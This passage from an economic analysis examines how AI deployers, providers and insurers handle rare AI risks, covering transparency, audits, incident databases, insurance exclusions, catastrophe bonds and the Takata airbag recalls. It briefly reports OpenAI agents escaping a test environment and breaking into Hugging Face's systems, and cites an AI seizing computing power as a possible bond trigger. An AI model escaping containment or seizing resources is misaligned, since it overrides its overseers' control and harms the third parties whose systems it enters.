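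Suppose half the models on sale would cut the agency's yearly chance of a $40 million breach from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the agency bore the whole loss, a safer model would be worth an extra $100,000 a year to it (0.25% of $40 million). Since it cannot tell which models are safer, it will pay at most an extra $50,000 for any of them. A provider that spends $60,000 per customer on safety then loses $10,000, while one that spends nothing on safety still collects the extra $50,000. If half of the careful providers leave the market, safer models make up a third of those that remain, and buyers will pay at most an extra $33,000 or so. Eventually nobody sells a safer model, even though the agency would have paid $60,000 more for one it could recognise.

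The cost per customer is probably much lower in practice, because a provider can spread the cost of a safer model over thousands of customers. A careful provider might then stay in business, but it could always make more money by cutting the safety work as long as buyers cannot tell which models are safer. Buyers notice frequent mistakes within weeks, so the lemons problem applies mainly to tail risks, which most buyers will never observe.

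Sellers can sometimes show that a product is reliable by offering a guarantee, because a promise to pay for failures costs them less if the product rarely fails. AI providers' copyright indemnities work this way, but their standard terms offer no similar promise for breaches or wrong answers.

Sellers can also publish proof of quality. In theory, the best seller does so first, the next best follows to avoid looking worse than it is, and soon only the worst stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often fails in practice because sellers publish flattering results and withhold the rest. In the paper's experiment, people chose in each of ten rounds whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without any information, people delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much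 when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. With full information, people avoided the lemons but still delegated only 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment tested ordinary accuracy rather than rare disasters, but it suggests that even a rough measure of safety could help buyers.

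### What providers publish

Providers publish much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 providers had published capability evaluations of their flagship models. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, had evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. None disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests, so buyers could not tell how much of a good score came from the model having seen the questions in training.

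The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged, so the drop does not prove that providers became more secretive. But they found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

The highest transparency scores are evidence against the lemons argument. IBM scored 95, and the three most transparent providers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that business customers may reward openness. But most deployers use other providers. Nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which scored between 35 and 46. Only four of the 30 products had safety documentation for the agent itself as well as for the underlying model.

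Outside audits could make a provider's statements more credible, though auditors may hesitate to fail the companies that pay them, as has happened in the food industry. Auditors also need access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only external investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

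The access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is checking. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that when measuring how differently a model treated two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. An employer could therefore learn a good deal about bias in a recruitment tool just by running many applications through it. Access to the internals mattered much more for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the evidence.

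### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents might let deployers learn from incidents they haven't experienced themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where shared accident reports have helped make flying safer. The database accepts reports of near harm as well as harm.

AI incident databases rely mainly on news coverage, and seven contributors had submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The databases therefore tend to omit events that never make the news, such as a near miss that appears only in a travel agency's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that they lack activity logs and details of the systems and tools involved, which developers hold and have little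 incentive to share. They also don't record how many interactions went well, so a deployer can use them to learn what kinds of failure to test for, including some it may not have imagined, but not to estimate how likely those failures are.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three such databases and compared 1,901 of them with financial filings by the companies that had supplied or deployed the AI. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, they did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in their next filing. They mentioned it both times in 45% of cases and added it afterwards in only 5%.

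The last group should have been much larger if companies recognised risks only after harm, so harm seems to have made little difference to what they disclosed. The result depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. If any AI harm counts as a match, the share that companies never mentioned falls from 50% to 26%.

### Paying for tests that help everyone

Suppose 100 agencies use the same model, and a $300,000 investigation would find a fault that costs each of them $20,000 a year in expected losses. If the provider then fixed the fault, the agencies would save $2 million a year in total. But no single agency will pay $300,000 to save $20,000 a year, and each would prefer to let another one pay. They could split the cost at $3,000 each, but any agency could refuse to contribute and still get the safer model, which economists call free-riding.

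A buyer 20 times as large would save $400,000, enough to justify funding the whole investigation alone. Such buyers are most likely to be large banks, governments, and software companies that build one model into thousands of customers' products. They can hire specialists and may be able to negotiate better access. Smaller deployers benefit if the large buyer gets the provider to fix the fault, but not if the buyer adds a safeguard to its own system without telling anyone.

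Providers are even better placed to detect rare failures. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models can process billions of queries a day, so a provider could see 600 million interactions in less than a day. But it may not recognise the failures, because it does not know whether a passport number in the chatbot's answer belongs to the customer who asked.

A deployer also can't free-ride on others' tests to find faults in its own setup. If the agency connects its chatbot to passport records, other agencies' tests will not show whether that connection is secure. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often deployers skip tests because they expect others to run them. The 81% of British financial firms that rely on vendor assurance may be free-riding, or they may have decided that the vendor is better at testing.

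### When it is cheaper not to know

Some deployers may prefer not to investigate, because a company that knows about a fault and leaves it alone looks worse in court than one that never found it. Suppose the agency has a 0.5% chance of a breach each year and would owe $8 million if a court then found it negligent. If it had never tested the chatbot, it would have a 50% chance of losing the case, so its expected liability would be $20,000 a year (0.5% × 50% × $8 million). If it had found the fault and done nothing, it would be certain to lose, and its expected liability would be $40,000 a year. Fixing the fault would cost $60,000. The agency is therefore at least $20,000 a year better off not knowing about the fault, even if the fix would prevent $100,000 of expected harm by halving the chance of a $40 million breach.

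This advantage disappears if courts treat a failure to test as negligent in itself. The tribunal in Moffatt's case came close when it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, without asking whether the airline knew about the wrong answer. Ignorance also does not prevent the breach, so a company that would bear most of the loss through lost customers or repair costs still has good reason to test.

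There is little evidence that deployers deliberately avoid learning about a model's risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that providers publish less about risks than capabilities partly because disclosure could expose them to lawsuits, but withholding a test result is different from refusing to run the test. Many deployers probably skip testing simply because it is expensive and seldom finds anything. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether deployers test more when lawyer-client privilege protects the results, as it did for Workday's bias tests. Privilege does not make a test cheaper to run, so a large increase would suggest that deployers had been avoiding tests for fear of the results.

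## How insurers price, exclude and limit AI risk

Insurance could make a travel agency pay for a latent risk every year, whether or not a breach happens. An insurer with many such customers would also see enough breaches to estimate their probability, which no single agency could do from its own records. So far, insurers do little of this for AI. Most still don't mention AI in their policies, and several of the largest American insurers have sought the right to refuse AI-related claims.

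### How a premium can reward a precaution

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's running costs and a margin for uncertainty. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the agency's 0.5% yearly chance of a $40 million breach would need $200,000 a year for claims alone, or $100,000 if the agency bought the $60,000-a-year precaution. If the insurer passed on the whole saving, the agency would pay $40,000 a year less overall, even after buying the precaution.

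Premium discounts work even on managers who judge rare events badly. A manager who is certain that no breach will happen can still see that spending $60,000 takes $100,000 off this year's premium, and so can one who plans to leave in two years. Either might choose not to buy insurance, but many business customers refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove that they are insured, as *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. The paper's sponsor, Fathom, developed the scheme for licensing AI auditors that the paper recommends.

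The discount has to be at least $60,000, or 30% of the premium, to change the agency's decision. If the insurer charges $200,000 either way, the precaution only adds to the agency's costs and the insurer keeps the saving. An agency with full cover and a flat premium has less reason to take care than one with no insurance, a problem known as moral hazard. A deductible, which makes the agency pay part of each loss, would have to exceed $24 million to justify the $60,000 precaution. With a $5 million deductible, the precaution would save the agency only $12,500 a year.

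Flat premiums can also drive away careful customers, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half of all agencies have taken the precaution and have an expected loss of $100,000, while the other half have an expected loss of $200,000. If the insurer charges everyone the average of $150,000, the careful agencies may decide to go without insurance. Only the riskier half would remain, and the premium would have to rise to $200,000.

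To offer a discount for a precaution, an insurer has to check that it exists and stays in place. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI and that most answers were based on opinion.

Liability insurance can turn an uncertain future cost into a yearly premium, but even an insurer with perfect information would price only the losses it has to pay, which exclude any harm the law doesn't require the insured company to compensate. If the agency would owe its victims only $8 million, a fair premium for liability insurance is $40,000, and no discount on that premium could justify spending $60,000.

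Insurers also charge more when they don't know the probability of a loss, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Part of this is prudence. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each breach costs $40 million, and the yearly chance of a breach is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average chance is 0.5%, so $200 million in premiums would match the expected claims. But if the true chance is 0.9%, the insurer will face nine claims in an average year, which cost $360 million. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this risk, because the same error affects all of them.

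Investors in catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a disaster, have usually demanded the expected loss plus a premium of two to five times that amount, and more for new or poorly understood risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). AI may warrant a high multiple because restricted access to the most advanced models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS.

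### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurance is affordable because customers rarely all suffer losses in the same year. Suppose again that an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $40 million breach, and charges each $200,000. At one extreme, the breaches are independent. At the other, every agency uses the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in that model that would harm them all at once.

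| | Independent breaches | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | about 12 | 1,000 |
| Cost of that year | $480 million | $40 billion |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $280 million | $39.8 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital per agency | $14,000 | $2 million |

The last row assumes that investors want an extra 5% a year for money they could lose. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200, so the example is not unusually cautious. The expected loss is $200,000 per agency in both cases, but the cost of capital adds only 7% to the premium when breaches are independent, while a shared fault raises the premium to about $2.2 million, 11 times the expected loss. No sensible agency would pay that, so the insurer is likely to refuse cover,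 cap its payouts or exclude failures of the shared model.

Insurers already cover some correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a faulty AI model is harder to insure because there is no outside event to define the loss and no equivalent of wind speed to measure its severity. Insurers can also offset hurricane losses in Florida with premiums from places that had calm weather, but a Florida hotel and a Japanese bank may use the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses at both. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the 37 contributors also include academics, Anthropic and OpenAI staff, and employees of other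 insurers.

A real fault would probably not harm all of a model's customers equally. It could expose passport records only where a deployer had given the model access to them, and the provider might fix it before most attackers heard of it. Ordinary cyber risk can also cause losses at many companies at once, so the difference between it and AI risk here is probably one of degree. CSIS argues that AI is worse because a conventional breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, but its paper's own example of a correlated loss is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when an update to conventional security software crashed computers around the world. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of outages like this at tens of billions of dollars.

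Even a small correlation matters. If only a tenth of each agency's risk comes from the shared model, the chance of a $40 billion loss is 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000. An insurer that prepares for the worst year in 200 could leave that loss out of its calculations. It would then have a 99% chance of getting through the next 20 years without discovering the mistake, so insurers can overlook a tail risk for the same reason that deployers can.

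### Silent AI cover

For most of AI's commercial history, a deployer's ordinary business insurance may have covered AI losses without the deployer asking for it. Insurers call this silent AI cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes such losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in professional, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance. According to the law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a privacy claim over biometric technology might fall under a cyber, technology or general liability policy, and a cyber or property policy might cover losses from an AI failure that disrupted a supply chain.

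In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, according to Trout and colleagues. That figure is useful to a company that sells explicit AI insurance, and nobody can measure silent exposure precisely because insurers don't record it. Others in the industry support the general point. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

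Under silent cover, an agency's general liability insurer charges the same flat premium whether the agency has no chatbot, one it tested carefully or one it deployed recklessly. The agency may be paying for insurance against AI losses, but the premium doesn't depend on how likely those losses are.

Silent cover is also unreliable, because nobody knows what the wording means until someone makes a claim. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market has no clear standard, most insurers remain silent, and disputes could arise over several kinds of policy. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, are less worried. According to CSIS, they pointed out in May 2026 that existing policies are already paying some AI claims, and predicted that a specialist market would develop as it did for cyber risk.

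### What the new exclusions remove

Insurers' retreat from silent cover began in earnest with the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers. ISO published six forms for excluding generative AI in July 2025, and insurers began asking state regulators for permission to use them a month later, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Three of the forms, all for commercial general liability insurance, became available in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's summary of them.

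| ISO form | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The broadest form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the form defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This definition plainly covers a travel chatbot.

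Other exclusions are broader. CSIS describes one filed by the insurer W.R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation might be enough to remove cover. Victims usually want to sue someone with insurance, so their lawyers may avoid mentioning AI, which would also keep the incident out of the public record. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, reports that another insurer, Hamilton, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

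The ISO forms affect only general liability insurance. If the travel agency's chatbot recommended a closed mountain road and a customer crashed, the broadest form could leave the agency uninsured. It would make little difference to the passport breach, which would normally fall under a cyber policy. It also wouldn't have affected a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada, because general liability policies don't normally cover a purely financial loss.

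One widely quoted measure exaggerates how far insurers have retreated from AI risk. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, or about 80%. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and some policies aren't meant to cover some risks, as with employment insurance and data breaches. The same table shows that cover was still available for AI-related privacy breaches under cyber insurance, injuries under general liability insurance and discrimination by hiring tools under employment insurance.

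### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Insurers send requests, called filings, to state regulators before using new policy wording. The most detailed count of filings for AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, as Rosanes reported in August. Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion.

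The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), wrongly describes these records as policies. An insurer can file the same form in dozens of states, and it doesn't have to use a form that is in force. The number of policies could therefore be far lower than 2,369, or far higher, since one filing can apply to many thousands of customers.

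By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own versions, according to the same article. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests that large insurers' subsidiaries had made by April. But AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July expected that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until customers renewed their policies.

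John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, writes in Tufts Now that some exclusions may be difficult to apply because it can be hard to prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack.

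The exclusions are partial evidence that companies sometimes price AI risk before harm occurs. Insurers asked for them before any fault in a shared model had caused thousands of claims, and refusing to cover a risk is one way to price it. But insurers had already seen lawsuits. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to data cited by CSIS from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits.

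### The new policies and who buys them

As some insurers withdraw, others now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla AI covers inaccurate or invented answers and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, according to CSIS.

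Insurance for smaller deployers arrived only recently. On November 13, 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). On December 2, another cyber insurer, Coalition, announced policy changes that confirm and expand its cover for AI (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026).

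AIUC comes closest to making deployers take precautions before it insures them. It sells insurance for AI agents alongside its own safety standard, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. To get cover, a customer must be certified against the standard, which involves outside tests every three months. This partly solves the verification problem, at least for companies willing to be tested.

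Explicit AI cover may still omit the losses that a deployer can do least about. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy, but only for companies with their own models, according to CSIS. A company that only used ChatGPT gained no cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model provider until they are able to insure such losses. This exclusion makes sense for the insurer with 1,000 claims in the table, but it could leave the agency with a policy that has "AI" in its title and doesn't cover a fault in the AI model.

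The number of deployers that have bought these policies is not public. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators start collecting data on the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. In the Geneva Association's 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. For an agency that pays $100,000 for its existing insurance, a 10% increase would add only $10,000, while fair cover for the $40 million breach costs $200,000.

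There is even less evidence on whether deployers know what coverage they have lost. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked. The article has ties to Testudo, which would gain if clients checked and found a gap.

Deployers' behaviour depends heavily on whether they know what their policies exclude. Suppose an agency's policy excludes the $40 million breach, so the agency would owe the whole sum. If it knows about the exclusion, it has good reason to buy the $60,000 precaution. If it thinks its insurer would pay, the precaution seems to save it nothing, so it may go without and still bear the full loss if the breach occurs.

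Britain's Lloyd's market faced the same problem with silent cyber cover. From 2019 it instructed its insurers to state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses, starting with some types of insurance in January 2020. CSIS recommends something similar for AI, as do Trout and colleagues. Such a requirement would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but deployers would know which risks they still had to manage.

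### The case that cyber insurance did little for security

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to mostly protect companies against lawsuits rather than make them safer, because they think cyber insurance has done the same.

Companies kept many cyberattacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. When attackers changed their methods, old data became less useful. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. This fits the wider claim about latent risk, since insurers themselves raised their prices after the losses.

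Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company had two-factor authentication but not whether it was set up properly. Customers and brokers disliked more intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry. Under such pricing, the agency in the earlier example would pay for the precaution and get no discount.

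The lawyers whom insurers supply after a breach sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because they feared victims would use the information in court. The insurers then lacked the evidence they needed to work out which precautions were worth rewarding.

An insurer might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than testers. Suppose its customer would owe $8 million after a breach. The $60,000 precaution saves the insurer $20,000 a year in expected claims. A legal team that halves what the victims recover, to $4 million, saves it the same amount. But the insurer pays the lawyers only if there is a breach, so a $1 million legal bill has an expected cost of $5,000 a year. The lawyers are the better investment for the insurer, although they don't reduce the $40 million of harm.

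### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers can learn from it. The underlying research began before Trout joined AIUC, which did not fund it. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud companies, and broadly agree on requiring some safeguards, such as two-factor authentication. AI may be easier to assess than some older technologies because an insurer can cheaply test a live system by attacking it. This works for frequent failures but provides little evidence about a one-in-200-million breach.

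Trout also argues that crude premiums can reduce risk if they rise with the scale of deployment. Suppose an insurer charges 20 cents for every customer record that a chatbot can open. An agency with a million records pays $200,000 and can halve that by restricting the chatbot to 500,000. The insurer would still give no discount for testing, but the agency would at least ask how much access the chatbot needs. This works only if the premium depends on the use of AI. A premium based on revenue, as most cyber premiums have been, would stay the same however many records the chatbot could open.

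In the longer 2025 paper, Trout argues that the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers are more likely to reduce harm where companies had too little reason to take care before they were insured. Where customers can see that a product is dangerous and stop buying it, insurance may add little except moral hazard. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers.

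One reason is that a large insurer gains from research that no single company would pay for. In the earlier example, a $300,000 investigation would save each of 100 agencies $20,000 a year. An insurer that covered 16 of them would save $320,000 in the first year. Insurers have sometimes acted on this incentive. American fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and car insurers later paid for crash tests. Trout and colleagues report that a project pooling insurers' malpractice claims showed anaesthetists how to prevent common accidents.

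These successes mostly involved accidents that happened often enough to study. A house fire also leaves visible evidence, whereas a model's fault may disappear in the next update. If several insurers compete to insure the 100 agencies, each may wait for another to pay for the investigation, as the agencies did.

### What nuclear insurance shows

Nuclear power is a better test of how insurers handle rare disasters. Private insurers would not cover American reactors on their own, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a government backstop. Insurers have inspected plants and rated their safety ever since. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Across 100 reactors, that is a serious incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every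 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

This is impressive because insurers had almost no claims data. It suggests that people who expect to pay for a disaster may think harder about its probability. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. A federal regulator was supervising the same plants, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

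The nuclear comparison also fits model providers much better than deployers. As CSIS points out, there are about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while AI runs in millions of business processes. An insurer can send an engineer to every reactor but not to every travel agency, and the agencies may change their systems the following week. Trout's main proposal is aimed at a few major AI developers. The record of cyber insurance is a better guide to what ordinary deployers can expect, and it gives Schwarcz and Wolff the stronger case on deployers. Their evidence, however, comes partly from a period before insurers began scanning customers' systems.

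Wolff has since described the later cyber market a little more favourably in Tufts Now, writing that insurers gave customers better security advice as incidents and data accumulated, and that regulators became more active after an attack on a large American oil pipeline. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s but became mainstream only after a series of major breaches between 2013 and 2017, according to CSIS. If AI insurance takes as long to become mainstream, it will come too late to make today's deployers more careful.

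### Making insurance compulsory

A small deployer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. An agency with only $15 million to lose has an expected loss of $75,000 a year, so it will not pay $200,000 for full cover. The government could change this by requiring deployers to carry $40 million of insurance before any of their chatbots can open passport records.

The agency would then have to ask an insurer for a quote. The insurer would examine the system and offer a premium of $200,000, or $100,000 with the precaution. The agency would either buy the precaution and pay $160,000 in total, or decide that access to passport records was not worth that much. Either result would be an improvement, and the victims of any breach would get paid. Massachusetts applied the same idea to cars in 1927.

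But the insurance requirement fails if the insurer charges everyone $200,000. It also does little if most victims cannot prove their claims, because the insurer could then offer only a small discount. If no insurer will sell the cover, the requirement effectively bans the product. Current limits of $25 million to $50 million suggest that this could happen to large deployers quite soon.

Trout prefers a narrower requirement, under which a few leading AI developers would have to insure only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would buy this cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. If five equal members shared a $10 billion loss, the four that did not cause it would bear $8 billion, so each member would have a strong reason to inspect the others. Nuclear operators already have a mutual of this kind.

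The plan would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Premiums paid to a captive stay within the same corporate group, so no outside insurer would check the developer's safety. Large technology companies already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them.

A mutual with five members cannot spread risk widely, and its members might all underestimate the same danger. They are also competitors, so a safety inspection could expose trade secrets or become a way to slow down a rival. Membership rules would have to let new developers in. Trout suggests that if the companies did not form a mutual, the government could require them to buy cover and make insurers provide it through a joint pool, probably at a higher price.

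Neither a mutual nor a pool could easily pay for the largest disasters. The usual answer is to divide the loss into layers, as the Price-Anderson Act does. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch a version with roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $40 billion loss would leave the government to pay $19.5 billion. Unless the government charged for that cover, developers would have no reason to take account of the last layer. Losses on this scale have disrupted insurance before. The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many of them then limited or stopped terrorism cover, and the government had to step in.

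### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of relying on an insurer. In the version that AI Frontiers proposes, an AI developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors an annual fee called a coupon. If a specified AI catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

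This has a real advantage over insurance, because the money is there from the start and a bankrupt insurer cannot lose it. The proposal assumes that a catastrophe would cost investors 2% of their money in an average year, and that they would want four to six times that amount for the uncertainty. The coupon would then be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, or about 1% of the $40 billion loss. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most an eighth of the loss. The 2% is also an assumption that isn't based on any loss record.

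Each developer's coupon would depend on an independent index of its precautions, so safer developers would pay less. Nobody has built the index yet. Even a 20% discount would save a developer paying about $10 million a year only $2 million. According to AI Frontiers, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the discount alone would probably not change much.

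Defining a catastrophe is also difficult. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages may pay years too late. One that pays after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might cause no damage, or the damage might come from something else. Disputes over such definitions can also last years. The drug company Merck had $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and it argued with its insurers over whether the attack counted as an act of war until they settled in January 2024.

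Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably drive down technology shares at the same time, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would want a higher coupon or a way to bet against those shares. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody would buy such a bond at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But investors might equally avoid it because they don't understand its trigger.

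A bond's value to deployers would depend mainly on who receives the money. A bond that pays a developer's legal bills does little for a travel agency whose contract limits its claim to the last 12 months of fees. The agency would benefit only if the terms let deployers or their customers claim directly.

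## What product recalls show about buyers of components

Carmakers and food companies rely on parts and ingredients they did not make, much as a travel agency relies on an AI model it did not train. A faulty airbag can sit harmlessly in a car for ten years, so it is a latent risk, like an undiscovered fault in a chatbot. Decades of recalls also provide much better evidence than we have for AI about what these companies knew before an accident and what they did after it.

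### Takata's cheaper airbag

In the late 1990s General Motors learned that Takata, a little-known Japanese supplier, had designed a much cheaper airbag. Linda Rink, then a senior scientist at GM's existing supplier, Autoliv, told The New York Times that GM had told Autoliv to match the design or risk losing its business. Her team heard that Takata's inflators, which fill the bag with gas, were as much as 30% cheaper per module, which would have saved GM several dollars per airbag. The Times's 2016 investigation also appeared in the Anchorage Daily News as *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag*.

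Autoliv's chemists took Takata's airbags apart and found that they used ammonium nitrate as a propellant, an explosive compound that breaks down when it gets damp or its temperature changes. When they set off a mock inflator, it blew the test equipment to pieces. Autoliv refused to copy the design. Its former scientists understood that the company had also warned other carmakers, which implies that it warned GM, although none of them described delivering that warning. GM's spokesman said it was not appropriate to comment on discussions that took place two decades earlier between a supplier and "old GM", the company that went bankrupt in 2009. Honda's spokesman said the industry did not understand in the late 1990s that such propellants were risky.

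Honda's reply is hard to reconcile with what other companies were doing. Published research had warned about ammonium nitrate for decades. According to a memo from March 2000, a fertiliser company held early talks about supplying Takata with it, but the talks failed over liability. The airbag maker TRW used the compound, but freeze-dried it, welded its inflators airtight and fitted a valve to release excess pressure. TRW stopped using ammonium nitrate in 2006 because these safeguards were not cost-effective, apparently because they cancelled out the propellant's low price.

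Ammonium nitrate had advantages besides its low price. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, notes that it also allowed Takata to make smaller inflators with less toxic fumes. Still, a small saving can outweigh a large but unlikely expense. Suppose a carmaker saves $5 on each airbag by choosing a cheaper one, but would have to spend $100 to replace it in a recall. Before counting any compensation for injured drivers, the cheaper airbag is the better buy if the carmaker thinks the chance of a recall is below 5%.

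Carmakers also depended on tests they did not run. A former Takata engineer said that workers at a plant in Georgia retested leaking inflators until the helium used to detect leaks had run out, then gave the inflators new barcodes to hide the repeated tests. Honda said it learned of this only when its lawyers questioned the engineer years later. A consortium of American carmakers had called for extra stability tests on ammonium nitrate inflators in 2004, but apparently nobody enforced the requirement.

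The response to the first accidents was slow. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the first known airbag rupture happened in Switzerland in 2003 and the second in Alabama in 2004, which Takata assured Honda was an anomaly. Takata learned of three more in the first half of 2007. The first recall, which Honda announced in November 2008, covered only 3,940 American cars. By August 2016 the recall covered 64 million airbags, and ruptures had killed at least 14 people and injured more than 100. The American total later reached about 67 million. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, leaving carmakers with much of the cost.

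In 2016, seven carmakers were still fitting new models with Takata airbags that used ammonium nitrate. Takata said it had taken steps to protect the compound from temperature changes. These carmakers may not have priced the risk even after it had caused harm.

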